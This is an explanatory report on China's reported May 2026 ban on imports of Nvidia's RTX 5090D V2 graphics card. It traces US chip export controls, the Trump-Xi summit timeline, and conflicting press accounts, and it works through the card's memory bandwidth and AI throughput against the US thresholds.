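# China's May 2026 ban on imports of Nvidia's RTX 5090D V2

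## Background: Nvidia's chips and the two governments that restrict them

On 15 May 2026, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang was in Beijing with President Donald Trump's delegation, Chinese customs reportedly added Nvidia's RTX 5090D V2 graphics card to its list of banned goods. Nvidia, the American company that designs the most widely used AI chips, had made the card only for China and reduced its performance to meet US export limits. The Financial Times first reported the ban on 19 May, according to Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026). The ban remains a press report, and Colorful, a Chinese maker of the card, said in June that China had made no such decision (Mujtaba, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*, 2026).

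### One kind of chip for games and AI

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations at once. A computer's main processor has a small number of fast cores that work through varied tasks, while a GPU has thousands of simpler cores that apply the same operation to different numbers. Demand for GPUs first came from video games. A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, and the computer has to work out a colour for each one dozens of times a second. It can calculate most of them without waiting for the result of any other. Nvidia was among the first companies to sell GPUs to a mass market, in the early 2000s, according to *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing from the US Congressional Research Service.

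AI uses the same kind of arithmetic as graphics. The models behind chatbots are neural networks, which consist mostly of very long lists of numbers called weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by the weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer of the network. The sums within a layer don't depend on each other, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once, as it does with pixels. Nvidia can therefore use one generation of design for both gaming and AI. Its Blackwell generation includes the RTX 50 series of gaming cards and the B200, a chip for data centres.

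The two products differ largely in what surrounds the processor. A graphics card is a board for a PC or workstation that carries a GPU, its memory, a cooler and sockets for a monitor. A data-centre AI chip, such as Nvidia's H20 or H200, goes into a server with others of its kind and exchanges data with them over fast links (NVLink in Nvidia's case). It also has high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor and is faster and more expensive than the memory on a graphics card. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes high-bandwidth memory as critical for AI.

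The boundary between gaming and data-centre GPUs is not entirely firm. Nvidia (2026) told investors in its August 2026 quarterly filing that France's competition authority is asking whether they are separate categories. Chinese AI developers, cut off from Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips, had already turned to a gaming card, the RTX 5090D V2, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. In November 2026, Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, still listed cards that comply with US rules as one of China's two routes to Nvidia computing power, along with renting chips abroad.

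How useful such a card is to an AI developer depends on whether it is used for training or inference. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve its output, and inference runs the finished model. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of their arithmetic. Inference is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes a chip can read from its own memory each second.

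Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can run a language model. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights again for each token. If the weights take up 20 gigabytes and the chip reads 1,000 gigabytes a second, it can read them at most 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 times a second. A single user therefore gets at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the chip's arithmetic is. Doubling the bandwidth would raise the limit to 100. Real systems can partly avoid this limit, because they can serve many users in one pass and some models need only part of their weights for each token, but slow memory remains a handicap. Arithmetic speed, link speed and memory bandwidth can vary separately from chip to chip, which explains most of what follows.

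### Export controls and import bans

An export control is a government's rule about which goods may leave the country and who may receive them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export controls for chips. These usually require a company to apply for a licence before it ships a controlled product, and BIS can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. BIS can publish a general rule or, to move faster, write to a single company. Lowenstein Sandler (2022), a law firm, described these "is informed" letters as a rarely used way for BIS to require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk of military use.

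BIS can restrict Nvidia's chips even though they are made in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls can cover goods that companies abroad make with American technology, software or equipment. BIS extended the rule to advanced computing chips in October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

The buyer's government imposes an import ban, and its customs officers enforce it at the border. Because the United States controls its export licences and China controls what enters its market, either government can block a sale. After the May 2026 summit, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the decision to let the H200 into China was ultimately Beijing's, Asia Times reported.

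Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, has entries on both governments' restrictions. *Government restricts the export of NVIDIA chips to China and Russia* covers the first US restriction and lists an "export licensing requirement" that affects outward trade. *Government reportedly restricts the import of Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 gaming chips* covers China's 2026 ban and lists an import-related measure that affects inward trade, but classes the legal instrument as unclear. China also has export controls, including on gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, and the Congressional Research Service interprets them partly as retaliation for the American ones.

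### The US limits, 2022 to 2025

When the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced the chip controls on 7 October 2022, it said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military applications (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Besides this military concern, the Congressional Research Service lists economic motives, which were to keep the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's progress towards a self-sufficient chip industry.

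The main steps are listed below, with dates from Nvidia's filing where sources differ by a month or so, as they do on the H20.

| Date | US step | What Nvidia then had for China |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2022 | Licence requirement for the A100 and H100 | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Licence requirement for the A800, H800, RTX 4090 and others | H20, L20 and L2 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Plans for reduced Blackwell chips |
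| August 2025 | First licences for the H20 | The H20 again, at least on paper |
| December 2025 | Approval of H200 sales | The H200, subject to licences |

The first step came in late August 2022, when BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the A100, then its main AI chip, and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. The requirement was "effective immediately", according to the company filing quoted by SiliconANGLE (2022). A review in The Japan Times (2022) found that well-known Chinese universities and state-run research institutes had been relying on one of the restricted chips.

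The October rules turned this into a general limit, but a chip needed a licence only if it passed both of two thresholds, one for computing power and one, of 600 gigabytes a second, for its links to other chips. Nvidia therefore made the A800 by slowing the A100's links to 400 gigabytes a second without reducing its computing power. The H800 was an H100 with slower links (the Congressional Research Service gives 400 gigabytes a second, while CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives 300). Both were still capable AI chips, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the H800 for its language model.

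In October 2023 BIS changed its criteria to a chip's total processing performance and that performance relative to the chip's size, so slowing a chip's links no longer exempted it. The A800 and H800 now needed licences, as did the RTX 4090, a gaming card. The US government also blacklisted two Chinese GPU designers, Biren and Moore Threads, that same week, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, publicly warned Nvidia that if it again redesigned a chip to get around the limit while still enabling AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

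Nvidia responded to the 2023 rules with the H20, an H100 with fewer cores. The rules measured arithmetic speed, so the H20 was far slower at arithmetic, but it kept high-bandwidth memory, which the rules didn't measure. It was a poor substitute for the H100 in training but still good for inference because of that memory. BIS put a country-wide control on high-bandwidth memory itself in December 2024. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Huang arrived in Beijing on 17 April, shortly after this US restriction on H20 sales (Tam and Tam, 2025, *Nvidia CEO visits Beijing after U.S. bars chip sales to China*).

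Graphics cards went through the same cycle. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 in January 2025 and planned a reduced version for China, the RTX 5090D. Asia Times reported that the US government blocked the RTX 5090D too. A further reduced card, the RTX 5090D V2, went on sale in August.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into three tiers for chip exports, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power through third countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

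People disagree about how to describe Nvidia's practice of making reduced chips for China. CSIS discusses the A800 and H800 under the heading of "legal circumvention". Nvidia rejects talk of loopholes and the charge that it follows the letter of the rules but not their spirit. The dispute is partly about words, since nobody denies that the reduced chips were legal when Nvidia released them. The rules set published numerical limits, so a chip designer could work out exactly how much to remove to stay below them. Nvidia's American rival AMD also tuned chips for China to fall just under the thresholds. The stronger complaint is against the rules themselves, which in both 2022 and 2023 left unrestricted a property that AI developers could use.

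In August 2025 the Trump administration began to loosen its restrictions by licensing the H20, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. It approved exports of the H200 on 8 December 2025 (MUFG, *AI Chart Weekly*, 2025). The H200 does not fit the earlier cycle, because Nvidia had not cut it down for China. It is a standard Hopper-generation chip, more powerful than the H20, for which BIS had demanded a licence eight months earlier.

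By this time, however, Nvidia could not sell the H20s for which it held American licences, because the Chinese government restricted the sales. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product designed for China, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), citing a Financial Times report.

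Those refusals concerned chips that technology companies wanted for their servers. The RTX 5090D V2 was a card that gamers and 3D artists could buy, and Peddie's *Second best not good enough, says China* reports that the Chinese measure covered only this model. The reported refusal came from the government of China, the only country for which Nvidia had made the card. If events had followed the pattern of 2022 and 2023, US officials would instead have lowered the limit and Nvidia would have reduced the card's performance again.

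## What happened in Beijing in May 2026 and how it became known

### Huang's late invitation

On Monday 11 May the White House released the names of the business leaders who would travel to China with Trump, and Huang was not among them. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang joins Trump's trip to China at last minute* (Feng and Ji, 2026) puts the number of names at 17, while Quartz (2026) puts it at 16. Huang had told CNBC the previous Thursday that he would be honoured to join if Trump invited him, according to *Nvidia's CEO Joins Trump in China With AI in the Spotlight* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

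The news site Domino Theory reported that a source had told Reuters the White House wanted the trip to focus on agriculture and commercial aviation. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, thought Huang's omission reflected how politically sensitive Nvidia had become, and that the administration might not want to look as if one chip company were directing its China policy. When Huang turned up on the plane after all, Hsu revised his view and said there could be a deal on chips.

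Trump phoned Huang on Tuesday 12 May after seeing news coverage of the omission, according to a source in Reuters' *Nvidia’s Huang joins Trump’s China trip, spurring hopes for H200 deal*. CNBC, Bloomberg and the New York Times published similar accounts. The White House didn't confirm them. Its spokesman, Steven Cheung, said that Huang's schedule had changed and that he wasn't aware of Trump calling Huang before that. Trump denounced as fake news CNBC's report that Huang hadn't been invited, but he didn't say when he had invited him. The late call is fairly certain because four news organisations reported it, though they may have relied on the same source.

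Huang flew to Anchorage, Alaska, and boarded Air Force One while it refuelled there. Accounts date this to 12 or 13 May, and both are right because of the time difference. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang joins Trump on Air Force One* (2026) appeared at 11:44 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday 12 May, when it was early evening in Alaska and almost noon on Wednesday 13 May in Beijing.

The late invitation raised hopes of a deal on the H200, a data-centre chip that Washington had licensed for sale to China but Beijing had not let in. Reuters reported that a person at a big Chinese cloud provider saw it as a sign that the standoff could end well. Shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu soared in Hong Kong, and Nvidia's rose 2.2% in premarket trading. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden administration official, objected to Huang's inclusion,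 arguing that any deal to sell more chips to China would leave fewer for American companies. These hopes and objections concerned data-centre chips, whereas the RTX 5090D V2 had been on sale in China since August and Nvidia did not need a deal to keep selling it.

### Chips at the summit

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on Thursday 14 and Friday 15 May. Greer, the US trade representative, said in an interview quoted by the Taipei Times (2026) that 15 to 17 American chief executives spoke at Thursday's meeting about their companies' concerns. "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting," he said. He called H200 imports a "sovereign decision" for China and described Chinese officials as very committed to domestic production. Hunnicutt (2026) took Greer's comments as a sign that a breakthrough on the H200 was still far away.

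Before the summit, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, told Domino Theory that Xi would almost certainly want a commitment to "no new export controls". If Greer's account is right, Xi didn't ask for that commitment on Thursday.

Trump gave reporters a somewhat different account on the flight home. He said that China had not approved purchases of the H200 because "they chose not to, they want to develop their own", but that the subject "did come up" and something could happen on it, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026).

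The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Greer was talking about export controls, which are American rules, and Trump was talking about purchases, which need Chinese approval. Greer also gave his interview before the second day's talks, since Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026) is timestamped 12:13 a.m. UTC on 15 May, or 8:13 on Friday morning in Beijing. Trump spoke after those talks, so the H200 could have come up on Friday, or outside the main meeting. Greer's wording also allowed for some discussion, since he first said that export controls were not "a major topic" and only then that nobody had discussed them.

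On Monday 18 May, Huang told Bloomberg Television at an event hosted by the computer maker Dell that he had not discussed H200 sales directly with Chinese officials, but he acknowledged that the topic had come up between officials of the two countries, as The Edge Singapore reported. This supports Trump's account. Huang also said that the Chinese government had to decide how much of its market to protect, and added, "My sense is that over time the market will open" (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s CEO Sees China Opening Market to AI Chips From US* (2026)).

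News stories about the gaming card, including Tom's Hardware's, later repeated that line, where it reads like a reply to the ban. Huang was talking about AI chips, and he gave the interview the day before the Financial Times published its article, so he can't have been replying to the press reports. It is unclear whether he knew that customs had reportedly listed the card three days earlier.

CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* found little movement on chip controls at the summit despite Huang's presence. According to CSIS, neither government's official summary of the meetings explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. The two leaders did discuss AI safety, and China announced a bilateral dialogue on AI afterwards. Officials' reported remarks on chips were about export controls and the H200, so only the date links the summit to the gaming card.

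### The Financial Times report

The Financial Times reported that Chinese customs added the RTX 5090D V2 to a list of prohibited goods on Friday 15 May, the last day of the visit. The newspaper published its report on Tuesday 19 May, the day before Nvidia announced its quarterly results. The Financial Times had a copy of the customs document and had spoken to two people who knew about the matter.

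The list apparently already included Nvidia's H20 and H200, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Zakomoldina's *China blacklisted another Nvidia gaming chip during Huang's visit*. If so, customs extended a measure it was already applying to data-centre chips, rather than creating a new one for gaming cards in the middle of a state visit. The English version of Zakomoldina's article is an AI translation checked by an editor, so its wording may not match the original exactly.

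A copy of the document is better evidence than an unnamed person's recollection, because the journalists could read which product it named. They could also check it against what the two people told them, but readers can't repeat that check. Tom's Hardware, Asia Times and The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* spread the story, but they all repeat the newspaper's findings without quoting the document, so they are not further evidence that it is true.

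These accounts also give the day of the listing but not the hour. Trump's delegation left Beijing that same Friday, so customs may have listed the card before or after Huang left. The date doesn't show when officials decided on the listing, either. Huang joined the trip only three days before the listing, so they could have decided weeks before anyone in Beijing knew he was coming.

### The HKEPC report

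HKEPC, a Hong Kong computer hardware website, had different evidence, which came from companies that import and build graphics cards. Mujtaba's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA's RTX 5090 D v2* quotes much of its article in English. According to HKEPC, Chinese customs had told logistics companies that it would not issue import permits for the card. It had also told Chinese board makers, which build graphics cards around Nvidia's GPUs, that it would not clear the card for entry. Someone at one board maker said they did not know the reason. HKEPC also wrote that the ban had surprised Nvidia, but it didn't attribute this to anyone at Nvidia.

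HKEPC was more careful than some of those who repeated its report. It presented the ban as a rumour and ended by saying that it was still verifying the information with several sources. Mujtaba's quotation omits that last line, but it appears in a fuller translation that a user posted on a Canadian hardware forum (moocow, in *China banned RTX 5090 D2*). Peddie, a graphics industry analyst, mentions that HKEPC was still checking, but he also writes that board makers "confirmed" the customs notices and states as fact that Nvidia had no advance notice. Both statements are firmer than HKEPC's text, and he names no other source for them.

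Peddie also credits HKEPC, not the Financial Times, with the first report of the ban. HKEPC's article describes the US-China talks as recently concluded, so it can't be earlier than the end of the summit. Whether HKEPC had its own sources matters more than which outlet was first. It probably did, because the notices to logistics companies and board makers don't appear in summaries of the Financial Times report, and people in the trade would be the first to hear of them. If so, the two reports support each other, since the Financial Times relied on a document from inside the customs system and HKEPC on companies that received customs instructions. But the HKEPC report is much weaker and would not establish the ban by itself.

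### Where the accounts differ

The accounts disagree about what exactly customs did, and Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026) also gives a different date.

| Account | What Chinese customs did | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | Added the card to a list of banned goods | 15 May | Financial Times |
| The Next Web | Stopped granting import permits | 15 May | Financial Times |
| Asia Times | Added the card to a list and began blocking imports | 15 May for the blocking | Financial Times for the listing |
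| HKEPC | Told companies it would not issue permits or clear the card | No date | Unnamed people in the trade |
| Global Trade Alert | Restricted imports, "reportedly" | 20 May | Press reports |

The Financial Times, citing its sources, dates the ban to 15 May. Global Trade Alert counts it from 20 May, when press reports of it appeared, because it had no official notice with an earlier date.

It is unclear whether customs put the card on a list of prohibited goods or refused permits for it. Tom's Hardware reports a list and The Next Web reports permit refusals, but both cite the same Financial Times report, so at least one of them paraphrased it loosely. The card is kept out either way, but the difference affects how long the ban lasts and how anyone could tell that it had ended. A listed product stays barred until somebody removes it from the list, while officials who are merely refusing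 permits can grant the next application without changing any rule or telling anyone else. Both versions may also be true, since customs could have entered the card on an internal list and then told shippers not to expect permits.

The reports describe a ban on only one Nvidia gaming card, the RTX 5090D V2. Trivium China's headline referred to "some gaming chips", but its article names only that card, as does Global Trade Alert's entry. Asia Times reported that Chinese customers could still buy the next card down, the RTX 5080.

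The reports also use "chip" and "card" interchangeably, although Nvidia supplies only the GPU to board makers such as Colorful. A ban on finished cards would still let a factory in China import bare GPUs and build the cards itself, while a ban that included GPUs would stop production once the factory's stock ran out. The press accounts don't make clear which ban customs intended.

### Official replies and the ban's later status

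Neither Chinese customs nor Nvidia responded to the Financial Times' questions, according to Zakomoldina. Tom's Hardware also asked Nvidia for comment and had not received an answer when it published. About two days after the story broke, The Next Web wrote that Nvidia had not commented publicly on the ban and that customs had not published a formal notice.

Without the notice, outsiders could not know the ban's wording or legal basis. The Next Web listed a national-security review, a competition measure and simple enforcement of China's procurement policy as possible grounds, but had no evidence for choosing among them. No one had publicly given a reason for the ban, and HKEPC's contact at a board maker whose business depended on such cards could only guess at one.

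The clearest challenge to the story came from Colorful in early June. At Computex, a computer trade show in Taipei, the company displayed a new version of the supposedly banned card, with two power connectors and a fourth fan on the back for people who want to run it beyond its standard speed. When Mujtaba, who had reported the ban in May, asked about it, Colorful told him that no such decision had been made and that it was still making and selling the card.

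This is hard to reconcile with HKEPC's report. If customs had notified the board makers, Colorful should have been among the first to know. The company had a commercial reason to reassure dealers and customers, and Mujtaba doesn't say who at Colorful gave the answer or whether that person dealt with imports. But it would be odd to launch a new model of a product that can no longer enter its only market, unless the company had finished the design before the ban or had plenty of GPUs in stock.

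Colorful said it was still making and selling cards in June, and there is little reason to doubt this, since the company would know. It is compatible with a ban, because an import ban doesn't forbid sales inside the country, and a board maker with GPUs already in China could go on building cards for some time. Colorful also said that China had made no decision, but the Financial Times' document is better evidence of what the government did than a remark at a trade show. Most likely, customs did issue an instruction in May and the card was still on sale three weeks later. A shipment that cleared customs after 15 May would be evidence against the ban, but Mujtaba's article doesn't mention one. Customs may also have quietly withdrawn the instruction or never enforced it.

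Global Trade Alert lists the measure as in force, with no revocation date. This is weak evidence of what happened at the border later in the year, because the entry is based on the May press reports and its last noted update is from 22 May. Customs never announced the ban, so it could also have ended without an announcement.

Later news about Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia was mostly about the H200. In July China was considering letting companies buy limited numbers of H200s, according to TechNews' *中國擬有條件放寬輝達 AI 晶片採購禁令，實際數量可能不及市場需求一半* (2026), which cites The Information. In early November about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report relayed in ServerNews' *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026). Customs was thus still holding back Nvidia's data-centre chips almost six months after the summit, but this doesn't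 show that it was still stopping the gaming card.

A few days later Downing reported that Nvidia cards that comply with US rules were running short in China. A continuing ban on the RTX 5090D V2 would help explain the shortage, but so would strong demand from AI developers. The shortage alone therefore doesn't show whether customs was still blocking the card.

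## The banned card and how US limits shaped it

Nvidia's RTX 5090 and its two versions for China, the RTX 5090D and RTX 5090D V2, use the same chip, with 21,760 cores and the same clock speed, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* shows. Nvidia slowed the 5090D's AI arithmetic to meet one US limit, then cut the V2's memory to meet another. The RTX 5080, the next card down, has about half as many cores.

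| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090D | RTX 5090D V2 | RTX 5080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 32 GB | 24 GB | 16 GB |
| Bus width | 512 bits | 512 bits | 384 bits | 256 bits |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 1,344 GB/s | 960 GB/s |
| Advertised AI throughput | 3,352 | 2,375 | 2,375 | 1,801 |
| Launch | January 2025 | January 2025 | August 2025 | January 2025 |
| Chinese launch price | No official sale | 16,499 yuan | 16,499 yuan | 8,299 yuan |
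| May be sold in China? | Not without US clearance | Reportedly not since spring 2025, except leftover stock | Allowed by the US; imports reportedly banned by China since May 2026 | Yes |

The bus width is the number of data lines between the GPU and its memory. AI throughput is measured in trillions of operations a second on 4-bit numbers, and the figures come from Nvidia's specifications, such as *GeForce RTX 5090* and *GeForce RTX 5080*. The V2's price of 16,499 yuan, about $2,295, comes from *NVIDIA RTX 5090 D V2*, on the blog of the shop GamerTech Toronto. That is close to the $2,299 that Tom's Hardware gives for both Chinese versions, so the V2 cost about the same as the original 5090D but had a quarter less memory.

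The 5090D was on sale in China for only a few months. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China* reported that new US restrictions had stopped shipments and led to cancelled orders. According to a post quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new RTX 5090 D V2 for gamers in China*, the US government later gave Nvidia special approval to sell the remaining stock. The post is weak evidence, but such an approval would explain why the 5090D was back in shops shortly before the V2 came out.

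These changes had little effect on gaming performance. The Russian reviewer Воробьев (2026) tested an Inno3D V2 in *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2* and found it about 5% slower than the RTX 5090, and only at high resolutions. He concluded that the V2's limits matter mainly for work with modern AI models.

### The computing limit

The US measure of a chip's computing power is its total processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

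Total processing performance = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × bit length

A multiply-and-add step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets conventionally count each step as two operations. Data sheet figures already include this doubling, so a chip's score is its listed trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. The threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

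Nvidia's advertised figures need one correction first. BIS counts dense operations, in which the chip works through every number, including the zeros. Nvidia's figures assume sparsity, meaning that half of a model's weights are zeros in a regular pattern and the chip can skip them, which doubles its speed on paper. The chip maker Qualcomm (2025) cautions that headline figures of this kind can mislead people who don't know which way of counting lies behind them. With Nvidia's figures halved, the sums are:

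- RTX 5090: 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704
- RTX 5090D and RTX 5090D V2: 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750
- RTX 5080: 1,801 ÷ 2 × 4 = 3,602

The halving is almost certainly right, although Nvidia's product pages don't mention sparsity. Without the halving, the 5090D would score 9,500 and even the 5080 would score 7,204, and Nvidia could not have sold either card freely in China. Using the 4-bit figures is also reasonable, because doubling the bit length roughly halves the chip's speed, so the product of the two stays about the same.

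The RTX 5090 is 40% over the limit of 4,800, and the two Chinese versions are 1% under it. Nvidia had to cut the 5090's AI throughput by at least 28.4% to get below the limit, and it cut 29% without removing any cores. Peddie writes that Nvidia locked the throughput in firmware, the built-in software that controls the card.

The rule is more lenient towards gaming cards than towards data-centre chips. A data-centre chip also needs a licence if its total processing performance is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For the V2, that is 4,750 ÷ 750 = 6.3, so the same chip would need a licence if Nvidia designed or marketed it for data centres. The V2 doesn't need one because the density test doesn't apply to chips for other uses that score below 4,800 for total processing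 performance.

Under the text of the rule, even a gaming card above 4,800 is eligible for export to China through a licence exception called NAC (Notified Advanced Computing). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) later moved shipments that need no advance notice into a separate exception and kept NAC for those where the exporter must notify BIS first. An exporter could therefore have asked to send the full RTX 5090 to China under NAC, but Nvidia avoided having to ask by staying below 4,800.

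### The memory limit

The 5090D met the computing limit and was stopped anyway, and the likely reason is its memory bandwidth. Each data line on these cards carries 28 gigabits a second, and there are 8 bits in a byte:

- RTX 5090 and RTX 5090D: 512 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,792 GB/s
- RTX 5090D V2: 384 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,344 GB/s

The V2's lower bandwidth is usually attributed to a US limit of 1,400 GB/s set in April 2025, but no published rule from that month contains this number. Nvidia gave no figures when it told investors about the licence requirement for the H20 and chips that matched its bandwidth. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* concluded that BIS had apparently imposed the requirement through private letters to Nvidia and AMD.

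Nvidia's description, read literally, would not cover the 5090D, because the H20's memory bandwidth is about 4,000 GB/s, more than twice the 5090D's. If this requirement stopped the 5090D, BIS must have used a lower threshold.

The number comes from another chip maker, Intel, which told Chinese clients that its chips would need a licence at a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, an input-output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or a total of 1,700 GB/s, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*. The same three figures appear in the GAIN AI Act, a bill published by the Senate Banking Committee. The bill's drafters are unlikely to have chosen the same figures by chance, though the bill does not record what BIS wrote to Nvidia.

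The V2's design points to the same limit of 1,400 GB/s. Each memory chip on the card has 32 data lines running at 28 Gb/s each, so it adds 32 × 28 ÷ 8 = 112 GB/s. Nvidia used twelve chips, which give 1,344 GB/s. A thirteenth would have raised the total to 1,456 GB/s. Tom's Hardware notes that the board should have four empty places where the 5090D has memory chips.

The V2 also passes the other two tests that Intel described. Nvidia lists no NVLink for the RTX 5090, so a card of this design exchanges data with the rest of the computer through a PCI Express slot, at about 128 GB/s in both directions combined. Adding the memory bandwidth brings the total to roughly 1,470 GB/s, below the limit of 1,700.

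The reported limit applies to how fast a chip reads its memory, not how much memory it has. The V2 has 24 GB because Nvidia used twelve 2 GB memory chips. In principle, Nvidia could have met the limit and kept 32 GB by running all sixteen memory chips about a fifth slower. That might have been the better card for AI users, since a model that doesn't fit in memory runs very slowly or not at all.

By the time China reportedly banned the V2, the US government was prepared to license much stronger chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China below a total processing performance of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth limit covers graphics memory as well as high-bandwidth memory. The H200 has a total processing performance of 15,832 and a bandwidth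 of 4,800 GB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*. Both figures are more than three times the V2's. The full RTX 5090 is also far below the new limits, so an exporter could apply to ship it from the United States on the same conditions. The older, lower limits still determine which products need no licence.

### Running a model on one card

Memory capacity determines which models a card can hold. A model with 32 billion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up 16 GB, or about 18 GB with the extra numbers that 4-bit formats need. On a V2, this leaves around 6 GB for the record of the conversation, which the card also has to keep in memory.

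The V2 has to read 18 GB for each token, so its memory bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s limits it to about 75 tokens a second. The RTX 5090 and 5090D could reach about 100. Actual speeds are somewhat lower, but even 50 tokens a second is several times faster than most people read. The RTX 5080 can't hold this model because it has only 16 GB of memory.

The cap on AI throughput hardly affects one person running a language model on the card. A model with 32 billion weights needs about 64 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Even with 16-bit arithmetic, a card just under the US limit can do almost 300 trillion operations a second, enough for more than 4,600 tokens a second. A single user gets 75 tokens a second because the card spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. The card would have to serve about 60 conversations at once before arithmetic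 speed became the limit, and it would probably run out of memory first.

The lock matters more in training and when the card reads a long prompt, because the card can then process many tokens with each pass through the weights. Even so, the V2 has about twice the total processing performance of the H20, which makes up for its lower performance with 96 GB of much faster memory.

Nvidia's lock on the card's AI computing power removed 29% of the throughput but left the card able to run a mid-sized model quickly. This weakens HKEPC's argument, quoted by Mujtaba, that a ban would not help Chinese AI chips because Nvidia had already locked that power. Peddie makes the point more strongly, saying Nvidia had "already neutralized" the card for AI.

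### Why training is harder

Training a model takes far more memory per weight than running one. In the usual method, the computer stores each weight along with the correction it is about to make and running averages of past corrections, which takes about 16 bytes per weight. With this method, a 24 GB card can train a model of at most 1.5 billion weights, about a twentieth the size of the model it can run. Developers can get around this limit by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, a method called LoRA. One card can adapt a moderate-sized model this way, but it cannot train a large one from scratch.

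Slow connections between cards hinder developers who divide a larger model among many of them. Suppose eight processors train a model with 8 billion weights and combine their corrections after every step. At 2 bytes each, the corrections total 16 GB, and a common method of combining them requires each processor to send about 28 GB. A PCI Express slot carries about 64 GB/s in each direction, so the exchange takes about 0.44 seconds. The A800, whose links Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the 2022 rules, would need about 0.14 seconds. If the calculations between exchanges take only a few tenths of a second, the gaming cards are idle much of the time.

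The wait tends to get worse as the system grows, because cards in different servers communicate over a network that is usually slower than the slot each card plugs into. Good engineers can avoid part of the wait by having the cards send some results while they calculate others. But linking these cards is still a poor way to train a large model if data-centre chips are available.

The cards are also awkward to pack into servers. The one that Воробьев tested takes up three slots, draws up to 576 watts and needs very loud fans to stay cool. Eight would need 4.6 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the server.

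Joining cards for inference is easier. Each card can hold some of the model's layers and pass a small set of intermediate results to the next, so the slow connection matters much less. Two V2s could run a model with 70 billion weights this way, although they would be no faster for a single user than one card with enough memory.

### The 48 GB refits

One card with enough memory would be simpler. Mujtaba wrote in May 2026, citing unnamed reports, that many AI companies in China were refitting the V2 for this purpose with 48 GB, twice its original memory. He didn't say how many cards had been refitted or provide any tests of how well they work.

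Refitting a V2 with 48 GB of memory makes technical sense because the card could then hold a model with 70 billion weights. Such a model takes up about 40 GB at 4 bits per weight, which is too much for a standard V2 or even an RTX 5090. More capacity doesn't by itself make the memory faster, so the bandwidth of 1,344 GB per second would limit one user to about 34 tokens a second (1,344 ÷ 40). That is a comfortable speed for a chatbot. The refit also wouldn't change either of the figures that the US limits are based on.

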